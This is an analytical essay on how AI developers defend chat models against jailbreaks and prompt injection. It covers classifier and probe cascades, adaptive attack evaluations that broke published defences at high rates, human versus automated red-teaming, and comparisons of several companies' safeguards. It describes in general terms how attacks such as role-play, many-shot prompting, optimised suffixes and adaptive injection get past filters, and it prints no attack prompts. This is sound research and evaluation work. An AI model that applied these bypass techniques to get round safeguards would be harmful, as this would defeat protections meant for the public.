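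The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one cost about a third as much to run as the new main classifier and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the main classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The first stage, which has to process everything, uses more than three-quarters of that. Making it use less was therefore the best way to reduce the total further.

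For this Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, a very small detector that takes the activations the chat model has already computed and combines them into a score. If x is the list of activations at one token, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

σ(w · x + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe needs no language model of its own, so it adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens, which stops one odd word from condemning a whole answer. A probe also seems to notice different things from a separate classifier, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

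In the final system, a probe screens everything, and a combination of a probe and a separate classifier judges whatever the first probe flags. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier and about one twenty-seventh of that of the older pair. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would mean about 50 false alarms per attack in the earlier example.

That figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a company runs a system on real requests without letting it affect the answers. It shows that Anthropic could run the classifiers at full scale, but not that they were already protecting users. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The same was true of the two-stage version without probes until experts outside the bounty programme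 found universal jailbreaks for it with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the final system's good result may not last either.

### Detectors inside Gemini

The same month, Google DeepMind also published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and examine the prompt, not the answer.

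Very long prompts were the main difficulty. A standard probe scores each token and takes the average, so a short harmful passage has little effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 99,900 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for an entirely harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead would reveal the passage, but a long prompt also has more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. One probe that relied on the highest scores flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

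The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise between the two. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. The researchers trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones was about 22 times as expensive. The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a filter.

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
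|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by a model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe almost matched Flash overall at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean flagging about 700 harmless requests for each attack in the earlier example, too many for a company to block. When choosing thresholds, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

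They also tried a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Flash classifies the uncertain ones. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone. A cheaper setting still did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped for most of these comparisons.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. This is firmer evidence of use than exists for perplexity filters or SmoothLLM. But they also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and the selected probe missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

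### Where the parts came from

The basic filter came from content moderation. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic cite OpenAI's 2022 moderation paper as earlier work that used synthetic training data, and their system also combines written categories, generated examples and a fine-tuned language model. These similarities do not prove that Anthropic copied OpenAI, because several companies had published similar classifiers by 2025. Redwood's story project is another forerunner.

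The attacks in the training data came from users as well as researchers. Sharma and colleagues give DAN as an example of a universal jailbreak, along with another by Pliny, who publishes jailbreaks online. They also mention optimised suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of compliance. The method of having a model write new attacks clearly came from research. Sharma and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on automated red teaming for it, and that paper's first author, Ethan Perez, supervised their project.

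The standard of success owes more to computer security and robustness research. Moderation teams usually measure the share of harmful posts their filter catches. Anthropic tested whether a determined attacker could find even one strategy that defeated the whole defence, and paid people to look for it. Software companies had long run bounty programmes for the same reason, and Mądry and colleagues had trained models to withstand worst-case inputs. The 2019 paper on trigger strings and the 2023 paper on suffixes also use the word "universal", for a single string that works on many inputs. Anthropic applied the same idea to strategies, which can produce a different prompt for each question.

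Other parts came from neither jailbreak research nor users. Both the Anthropic and Google papers trace linear probes to 2016 work on what the layers of a network represent. Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to a 2001 paper on detecting objects in images. Engineers who needed to screen millions of conversations with little compute had good reason to draw on this work, whether or not they had read about adversarial examples.

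### Who needed a stronger screen

Sharma and colleagues say they did the work to meet commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous its abilities are. Their rules covered weapons capable of mass casualties, but not most of what early jailbreakers asked for, such as insults and advice on stealing cars. A company mainly worried about embarrassing screenshots would have chosen different categories, and would have struggled to justify using almost a quarter more computation to block so few requests.

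Google's paper gives a similar motive. It says the risk of misuse is real because current models can already help attackers significantly, and it quotes Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out needing stricter safeguards against help with such weapons. Concern about dangerous abilities seems to have determined how much these companies were willing to spend, and on which subjects.

Users' jailbreaks still mattered because they had shown that refusal training was not enough on its own. Anthropic's researchers had first tried fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, but found that the protection did not reliably carry over, for example from prose to code. Jailbreaks were also already famous when Anthropic published its policy in 2023, so the concern about weapons did not develop separately from them, since a dangerous ability is much less worrying in a model that always refuses to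 use it.

Developers would almost certainly have built filters for prompts and answers from user reports alone, and OpenAI had a filter before those reports existed. They would have had less reason to protect a few subjects so heavily, and without the methods for generating attacks they would have trained the filters on a narrower set of attacks. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless expect further weaknesses to appear, and they recommend combining the classifiers with other defences, including rapid response.

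## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

When a company announces that a defence stops 95% of attacks, the figure depends on which attacks it tried. If it tried prompts that had been public for a year, the figure means little, because the next attacker can study the defence and try something else. Security researchers therefore prefer to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs applied the same principle to military ciphers in 1883, writing that they should stay secure even if the enemy knows how they work.

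The difference is easy to write down. Let S(a, D) be the share of attempts in which attack a gets past defence D. A fixed test uses a list of known attacks, a₁ to aₙ, and reports

the average of S(aᵢ, D), for i from 1 to n.

An adaptive test tries to find

max over a of S(a, D),

where a can be any attack within the attacker's means, including one invented for D. If testers find an attack that works 60% of the time, they know that the maximum is at least 60%. Only a proof could tell them that it is no higher. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that researchers found such proofs for small image classifiers, but that most of the methods did not scale to large datasets or needed far more computation. For chat models a developer usually has to rely on determined attempts to break the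 defence.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

Image researchers repeatedly failed to test defences against attackers who adapt before they learned to do so. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed that their defences protected a classifier from an attacker who could see everything about it, but none included a proof.

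Seven of the nine defences relied on a weakness in the test. Gradient attacks follow the slope of the loss, and these defences made that slope useless, for example by adding random noise or a step with no slope. Images that fooled the classifiers still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing slope and averaged over the noise. Their attacks defeated six of the defences completely and one partly. Under attack, five of the seven classifiers got no more than 5% of images right when protected by the defence alone.

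Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on a hidden gradient. Its published claims held up, as the network still classified 47% of the altered photographs correctly, close to the reported figure.

The paper listed five warning signs of a hidden slope, such as an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. It warned that the signs might not cover every case. Four years later, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. A defence can pass every item on a fixed list of checks and still be weak, as it can with a fixed list of attacks.

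Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new image defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one, although almost all had passed adaptive tests run by their own designers. Under attack, most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate than undefended ones.

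The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the designers' own. The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, without changing it to suit theirs. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was partly because earlier papers had published successful attacks without explaining how anyone had thought of them. They showed their results to the designers, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked. The result shows that a designer's own adaptive test is poor evidence that a defence works, even when the designer is competent and honest. It doesn't prove that every defence of the period was weak, because the 13 defences were not a random sample.

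Carlini gave a more extreme example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A top security conference had published a defence for a classifier that was 92% accurate on ordinary images. The designers' own attack should have lowered the accuracy, but when Carlini ran it, the accuracy rose to nearly 100%. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's search, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

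He also described the field's best work, in case the example seemed unfair. Accuracy under attack had risen steadily until 2020, and he had been fairly optimistic. But it levelled off over the next four years, despite thousands of papers on this one small problem.

### How the rule reached language models

Some researchers applied the rule to chat models at once. Jain and colleagues designed attacks against their own perplexity filter within weeks of the first optimised suffixes, and the SmoothLLM researchers tried something similar. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most designers of language-model defences tested them on old collections of prompts, or with general search programs not adapted to the defence. They consider this worse than the state of image research ten years earlier.

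Designers had some excuse, because attacks on chat models could take a lot of computation. The search behind the 2023 suffixes tried 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. It was also harder than with image classifiers to tell when a test had gone wrong. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always succeed by swapping in another picture, so if an unlimited attack failed, the tester knew that the attack was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not work for chat models, where the attacker already has no limit and automated attacks often fail on models that people can jailbreak.

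Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, attacking each with the method they thought most likely to work. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, and the rest used a separate filter or a hidden check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The attacks broke all 12 defences, and most succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Circuit breakers failed on every request in the test, and StruQ, the two-level ranking of instructions from 2024, failed in every case they tried. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because a program that searches for a high score sometimes finds a fault in the scoring instead.

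The table gives their results for prompt injections against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which acted as an assistant in simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a template supplied with the benchmark. The adaptive attack is a program that revised the injected text based on how the assistant responded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
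| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% |
| Markers that set off trusted text (Spotlighting) | 75.3% | 28% | 99% |
| User's request repeated at the end (Prompt Sandwiching) | 73.2% | 21% | 95% |
| Filter (PromptGuard) | 72.2% | 26% | 94% |
| Filter (Model Armor) | 58.8% | 28% | 90% |
| Filter (Protect AI) | 39.2% | 15% | 90% |
| Filter (PIGuard) | 39.2% | 0% | 71% |
| Comparison with a second run (MELON) | 57.7% | 0% | 89% |

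PIGuard and MELON looked perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard gave some real protection, but the assistant completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. The results for GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, show the danger of relying on fixed tests even more clearly. The template never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a developer who used only the template would have concluded that the model needed no protection. The adaptive program succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

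The attacks on MELON also test Kerckhoffs's principle directly. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request, on the theory that an action which appears in both runs probably came from an injection. On Llama 3.3, an open model, the program got past MELON 76% of the time without being told about it, and 95% of the time with a full description of it. MELON was therefore weak even when the attacker didn't know about it, though secrecy helped a little.

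The count of 12 out of 12 excludes one family of defences. In a "plan-then-execute" system, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any outside text, so an injected instruction cannot add a new one. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. They add that such systems suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read an email before it can know what to do. Several of the researchers, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped to design one such system, so they were not neutral. But the argument can be accepted without trusting them, because an attacker can't change a plan that is already fixed.

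### People against programs

The same study compared the adaptive program with human attackers. More than 500 people entered an online contest with a first prize of $8,000. Entrants could see what the assistant did after each attempt, but they did not know whether a defence was in place. The contest covered only prompt injection, so it is indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

People and the program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

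Much of the crowd's advantage therefore came from its size. On one Gemini model protected by MELON, only 0.4% of submissions worked. If 500 people each made one independent attempt at that rate, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

People learn from their failures, so real attempts are not independent, and the contest's entrants could try as often as they liked. The program had only one run at each combination, with at most 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have improved its score considerably. But the program received a filter's confidence scores as feedback, which a member of the public would not have.

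*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, an earlier study, found a larger gap between expert human attackers and six automated attacks. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people had 30 minutes each to get a model to answer. On the three defences that people and programs attacked under the same conditions, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. Successful human attacks took about 15 minutes on average.

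The defences also ranked differently against human attackers. Cygnet, the commercial system that combines circuit breakers with other controls, had resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers alone, but people broke it more often, in 70.4% of cases.

The people in this comparison could hold a conversation, whereas the programs could send only one message, so the gap between them doesn't measure human ingenuity alone. About 92% of the people's successes on these requests took more than one turn, and a program that could also converse might have closed much of the gap. The 2025 contest is fairer in this respect, since people and the program both submitted a single piece of text, and the crowd still did better.

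The attackers in the 2024 study were professionals, and most had tested at least three leading models before release. Riley Goodside, whose experiments had made prompt injection famous in 2022, co-wrote the paper at the company Scale AI with Zifan Wang, one of the researchers behind the optimised suffixes. By 2024, some of the people who had found attacks as users were working with researchers who had found them by computation.

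The studies support the claim that a large and varied group of people who can see the result of each attempt will find attacks that a program misses. ChatGPT's early users were such a group, far larger than the contest's and working without prizes. The program also seems to have been recombining ideas that people had published, since Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in its attacks that was not already in the research literature or on the internet. Neither study shows that an average user is good at breaking defences, and only four of the 339 participants in Anthropic's public challenge passed every level.

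People may not keep this lead over automated attacks. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but five years later a program broke most of the defences it was tested against. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and later models may write better ones.

### Whether anyone can measure progress

Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic about the whole field, and titled the 2026 version of their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that researchers have moved from image problems they could not solve to language problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

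Defences are hard to test partly because it is unclear what counts as an attack. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has gained nothing. Defences are also hard to justify in theory, because nobody can state precisely what they should guarantee. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the one that judges the test, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

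The title overstates the paper's argument. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the typical case, but say that resistance to the worst case has barely improved. Some of their opponents reply that several layers of defence may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues answer that outsiders find it hard to test a complicated and secret system, and that similar secrecy in the past led to serious security breaches.

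Much of the disagreement is about whether the effort and resources an attack requires should count. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored them, and argue that a defence is not secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. That is the right standard for a claim that a defence is robust, but a company may reasonably take the attacker's effort into account. The one universal jailbreak against Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, and far fewer people will spend that long on an attack than will spend a quarter of an hour. Defences have improved in that they take more effort to break, though one published jailbreak can spare everyone else that effort.

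Schwinn and colleagues agree with most of the diagnosis but are more hopeful about fixing the problem. They want researchers to work on smaller problems with results that others can check. They also want benchmarks to test each type of harm separately. Some benchmarks count copying a copyrighted text as a failure, although certain models were never trained to avoid it, so the total score doesn't separate weak defences from different design choices. They also recommend shared leaderboards and open models, which do not change between experiments.

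Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined problems for papers that aim at scientific understanding, so the two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Well-defined problems will probably bring only modest gains, because accuracy in image research levelled off despite a precise goal and shared tests. The precise goal did let researchers see that they were stuck. In his talk, Carlini advised choosing problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first. Plan-then-execute systems follow that advice, because they limit what a deceived model can do without solving the deception.

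MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, published the most developed attempt at a common measure in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, began with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They gave eight open models each request directly, and then again in versions rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The score is the "resilience gap":

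share of safe answers to the direct requests − share of safe answers to the jailbreaks.

Unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three smaller models the increase was about 21 points, though three models are too few for a firm conclusion. Role-play was among the most effective methods, more than four years after Anthropic's staff first described it.

The benchmark meets several of Schwinn and colleagues' demands. It reports each hazard separately, uses open models and compares each model with itself. Its designers checked the automatic judges against people and found that the judges too often called safe answers unsafe and that the error rate was still above their target. They keep the exact prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them.

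However, this is not an adaptive test and is not presented as one. Every attack is a known method sent in a single message, and nobody adjusts it after seeing the model's answer. The 18.65% figure is an average over all attempts, which could be low even if one attack worked every time. It therefore cannot be compared with the rates above 90% that Nasr and colleagues report for attacks tuned to each target.

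Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the direct requests. They may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten text. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may be refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Shen and colleagues had suspected a similar safeguard in GPT-3.5, and typing errors were enough to get past it. A fixed set of prompts can miss this sort of weakness.

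### What users' reports could have taught

Developers could have learned from users alone that attackers adapt. When a defence blocked one wording, people soon tried another, even though they could only guess at how the defences worked.

A jailbreak report shows that one prompt works. In the formula's terms, it raises the lower bound on the worst case, but no number of reports can establish an upper bound. A lack of reports may mean that the defence is sound, that few people have tried to break it, or that those who succeeded are keeping quiet, as the Discord users did for more than three months. Reports also arrive only after an attack has worked on a public product. To test a defence before release, a developer has to explain to somebody how it works and ask them to attack it.

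Companies could have taken the idea of testing against attackers who adapt from security practice rather than image research. Cryptographers had for more than a century followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows how a system works, and software firms were already paying outsiders to find faults. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image defences, itself lists security against a real attacker as one reason for the work. A company with experienced security staff would probably have attacked its own chat model even if no one had studied altered photographs.

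Image research provided evidence of how such tests fail in machine learning. Most of the 13 defences studied in 2020 had passed their own teams' adaptive tests, but outside researchers broke all 13. This gave developers a specific reason to distrust good results from their own teams, which neither users' reports nor a general principle from cryptography could provide. The researchers who gathered this evidence later applied it to language models. Carlini worked on the studies of 2018, 2020 and 2025, and Tramèr on the last two. By 2025 Carlini was at Anthropic and Milad Nasr was at OpenAI. Their co-authors included Kai Xiao, who had helped to write OpenAI's paper on ranking instructions.

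Yet designers of language-model defences went back to testing against fixed lists of prompts, years after the evidence against this method had been published. They did not change their practice until researchers who had done that earlier work broke the new defences too. With only users' reports, developers would have learned each time that their last repair had failed, but they would have had less reason to doubt the test they used on the next repair.

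## Developers that faced the same jailbreaks and defended differently

By 2025 any developer of a chat model could copy the best-known jailbreaks from public forums and read the same research papers. Government institutes in the United States and Britain had begun to test the companies' safeguards, and they found very large differences in how well these held. This suggests that complaints, embarrassment and lost customers were not enough to produce good defences.

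### The American and British tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models for the US government, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

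Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives slightly different figures for detailed answers, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. She also reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, which can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4 because their weights are not public. If CAISI ran only the open models this way, it was partly comparing models on their own with complete services, which may have had filters.

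CAISI was also not a neutral party. President Trump's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". But a test from early 2025 had a similar result. Cisco, which sells security products, ran an automated attack with 50 harmful prompts, and DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of them. SecurityWeek reports that the attack succeeded 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time on the other models, so at least one other model was almost as weak as R1.

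In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Another expert might have needed much more or less time. AISI doesn't name the systems, but it credits the improvement to extra layers of defence, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

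AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and basic public jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack either, so a company can't expect a better model to come with better safeguards automatically. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a test of difficult science questions accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

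AISI says the differences between systems usually depend on how much effort and money each company puts into its defences, and which of its models get the best ones. AISI has seen more than most outsiders because it works closely with some of these companies, but its own help may account for part of the differences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team at AISI worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers, finding attacks and helping to defend against them. Companies that invite such testers are probably also the ones already trying hardest to protect their models.

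### Four American companies under the same attacks

A test from July 2026 avoids several of these complications. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four American companies, all of which keep their model weights private. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

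They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The table gives the results. The minimum costs for the last two models come from the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

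| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the zeros. With no successes in n random attacks, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Timm and colleagues use is

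z² ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96,

or about 0.4% for 1,000 attacks. The observed rates were 1.8% for Gemini and 6.3% for Grok. The gap was not new either, since the previous OpenAI and Anthropic models had also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

None of the attacks adapted to the model's answers, so the zeros show only that Claude and GPT withstood combinations of mostly public methods that still worked on the other two. According to Timm and colleagues, publicly described defences that other companies already used in their products could have protected the weaker models. Google and xAI therefore had both warning of the attacks and published ways to stop them.

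### DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2026

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every direct request for help with subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, so it would have seemed safe to a casual tester. But a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media still worked unchanged, with a 100% success rate.

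Results can also differ sharply within one company. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) used a different set of jailbreaks, which succeeded 9.6% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time on a variant called V3.2-Speciale. Both models have the same owner and face the same laws, so a company's general character can't fully explain its defences. Results also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. V3.2 resisted most of the jailbreaks in this benchmark, but the jailbreak that later defeated V4-Pro had been written specifically for that model.

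CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported capability and cost but no safeguard results. CAISI did test the safeguards of another Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), trying 30 public jailbreaks on each model it compared and using whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. On sensitive biological questions, it complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software faults.

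CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers without any filters, as a person who had downloaded the model would. This fairly represents what an attacker faces, but doesn't show how well Z.ai protects its own service. A second tester, F5 Labs (2026), also disagreed about the model. F5 Labs, which is part of a company that sells security products, gave GLM-5.2 a security score of 46.58 and called it weak.

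### Which explanations the comparisons can separate

Open weights can explain part of the gap. Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply train away its refusals or switch off a filter, and the developer cannot repair the copy. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closed models and also did badly, and DeepSeek could have blocked a known prompt on its own service. If CAISI's 8% was an average over all four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open, responded to at most 4 × 8% = 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. An open model can therefore resist a common jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's did, at least until somebody modifies it.

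The four American companies work under much the same laws, so law does not explain the differences between their defences. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes DeepSeek's weak defences to pressure from the Chinese Communist Party to build competitive models as fast as possible. That pressure may be part of the explanation, but Z.ai works under the same government and did better than DeepSeek in CAISI's tests, and xAI is American and did badly in FAR.AI's.

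State pressure can also make a model more restricted. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. Some of that difference may come from the Chinese text in its training data. If it comes from deliberate training, Chinese developers can control what their models say when they have a strong enough reason. CAISI did not report whether a jailbreak would undo the censorship.

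A company's age explains very little about its defences. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is younger than Z.ai, founded in 2019, and far younger than Google. Money may explain more. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, and Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's cheap training methods had weakened its safeguards. But Google could certainly have afforded stronger defences for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google is also the best evidence that employing robustness researchers is not enough. Its researchers had worked on adversarial examples since the earliest papers, had automated red teaming in 2022, and had recently built probes for Gemini, but this did not prevent 249 universal jailbreaks. Such staff may still be necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both employed people who had spent years breaking defences, and no company in these tests did well without them.

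Safety policies and commercial pressure are the hardest explanations to separate. Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies that tie a model's release to its safeguards, but they also sell to large businesses that worry about security. Google and xAI have published safety policies too, so having one does not distinguish companies with strong defences from those with weak ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly each company applies its policy.

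Comparing how the same model handles different kinds of request is more informative than comparing developers, because the company, its customers and its staff stay the same. AISI found that models were often much better defended against biological misuse than against other kinds. In the expert-built tests, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other fields stayed about the same or rose. This narrow focus, like that of Anthropic's classifiers, is more consistent with concern about catastrophic misuse than with concern about embarrassment. But AISI suggests developers may also focus on biology because they can block a subject with few harmless uses without annoying many customers.

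Customers probably matter more for prompt injection, since a business suffers directly when an outsider takes over its assistant. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests in which up to 15 attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. The contrast with the Gemini model that FAR.AI jailbroke is what one would expect from a company that puts its customers' losses first, though Argon is newer and Google may have improved all its defences in the meantime.

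### Whether pressure would have been enough

Those who think embarrassment and pressure from customers would have produced most defences anyway can point out that even the companies with the weakest defences built some. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, and a company would want that even without research on adversarial examples. They can also argue that companies never faced equal pressure. A company that gives its model away has fewer business customers to lose, and one that advertises a model with few restrictions may lose little when users jailbreak it. On this view, the companies with the most to lose built the strongest defences, and the others will follow when their own customers complain.

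xAI may have improved Grok's defences quickly because several public tests had embarrassed it. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, the lowest on its list, against 98.01 for Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.7 later scored 93.31 in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. If public pressure caused this improvement, it can work fast once it is strong enough. However, the scores are too erratic to be strong evidence, because F5 Labs had given the older Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July and 70.28 in August. The scores also do not show why Grok improved or what methods xAI used.

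The opposing argument is that the four American companies sold similar products in the same market, where users had been posting jailbreaks for more than three years. Yet finding a universal jailbreak cost at least 50 times as much for the two strongest models as for Gemini, and over 200 times as much as for Grok. Unequal pressure might explain xAI's weaker defences, but it is an unconvincing explanation for Google's, because Google has a famous name to protect and many business customers. Something else must have led OpenAI and Anthropic to spend more on defences against weapons and cyberattacks, most likely how seriously their managers took those dangers and how firmly their policies bound them.

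This second argument is stronger for how well defences resisted jailbreaks than for whether companies built them. Pressure was probably enough to get almost every company to build refusal training and simple filters, but it did not make all of them test their safeguards against known attacks and keep working until they held. The companies with weaker defences had the research to draw on as well as the pressure, so pressure alone would probably have produced defences no stronger than theirs.

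By the same reasoning, published research deserves only limited credit. Every company could read the same papers, so the papers alone cannot explain why some companies defended their models so much better than others. Research could improve a defence only where a company had decided to fund one and had staff who knew how to apply the research.
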